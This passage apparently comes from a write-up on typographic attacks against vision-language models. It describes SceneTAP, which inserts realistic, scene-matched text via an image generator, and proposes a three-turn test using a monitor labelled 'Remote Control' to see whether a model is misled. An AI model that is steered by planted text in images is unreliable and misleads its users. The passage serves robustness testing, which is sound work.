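Realistic lettering tests whether a model has only learned to spot pasted words. Waseda and colleagues describe SceneTAP, an attack that uses an image generator to insert text that matches the scene's perspective, lighting and occlusion. If a fine-tuned model resists plain overlays but follows the same word on a generated shop sign, it has probably learned what overlays look like. Someone should check these pictures by hand, because the generator may change the object or add a sign that makes the question ambiguous.

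Conversation is even further from the training data, which consists of single questions with short answers. Waseda and colleagues list the restriction to question answering as a limitation. A simple test could use three turns about the monitor with "Remote Control" written over it. The user asks for a description, then what the writing says, and then whether there is a remote control in the picture. The model should describe a monitor, read the words correctly and answer no.

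Scoring each turn separately would distinguish several failures. A model that has learned to disregard writing may say in the second turn that the image contains none. Another may read the words correctly but, having just written "Remote Control" itself, say in the third turn that the picture contains a remote control. By then the false words are in the conversation as text as well as in the image, and RIO-Bench has no training examples of that situation.
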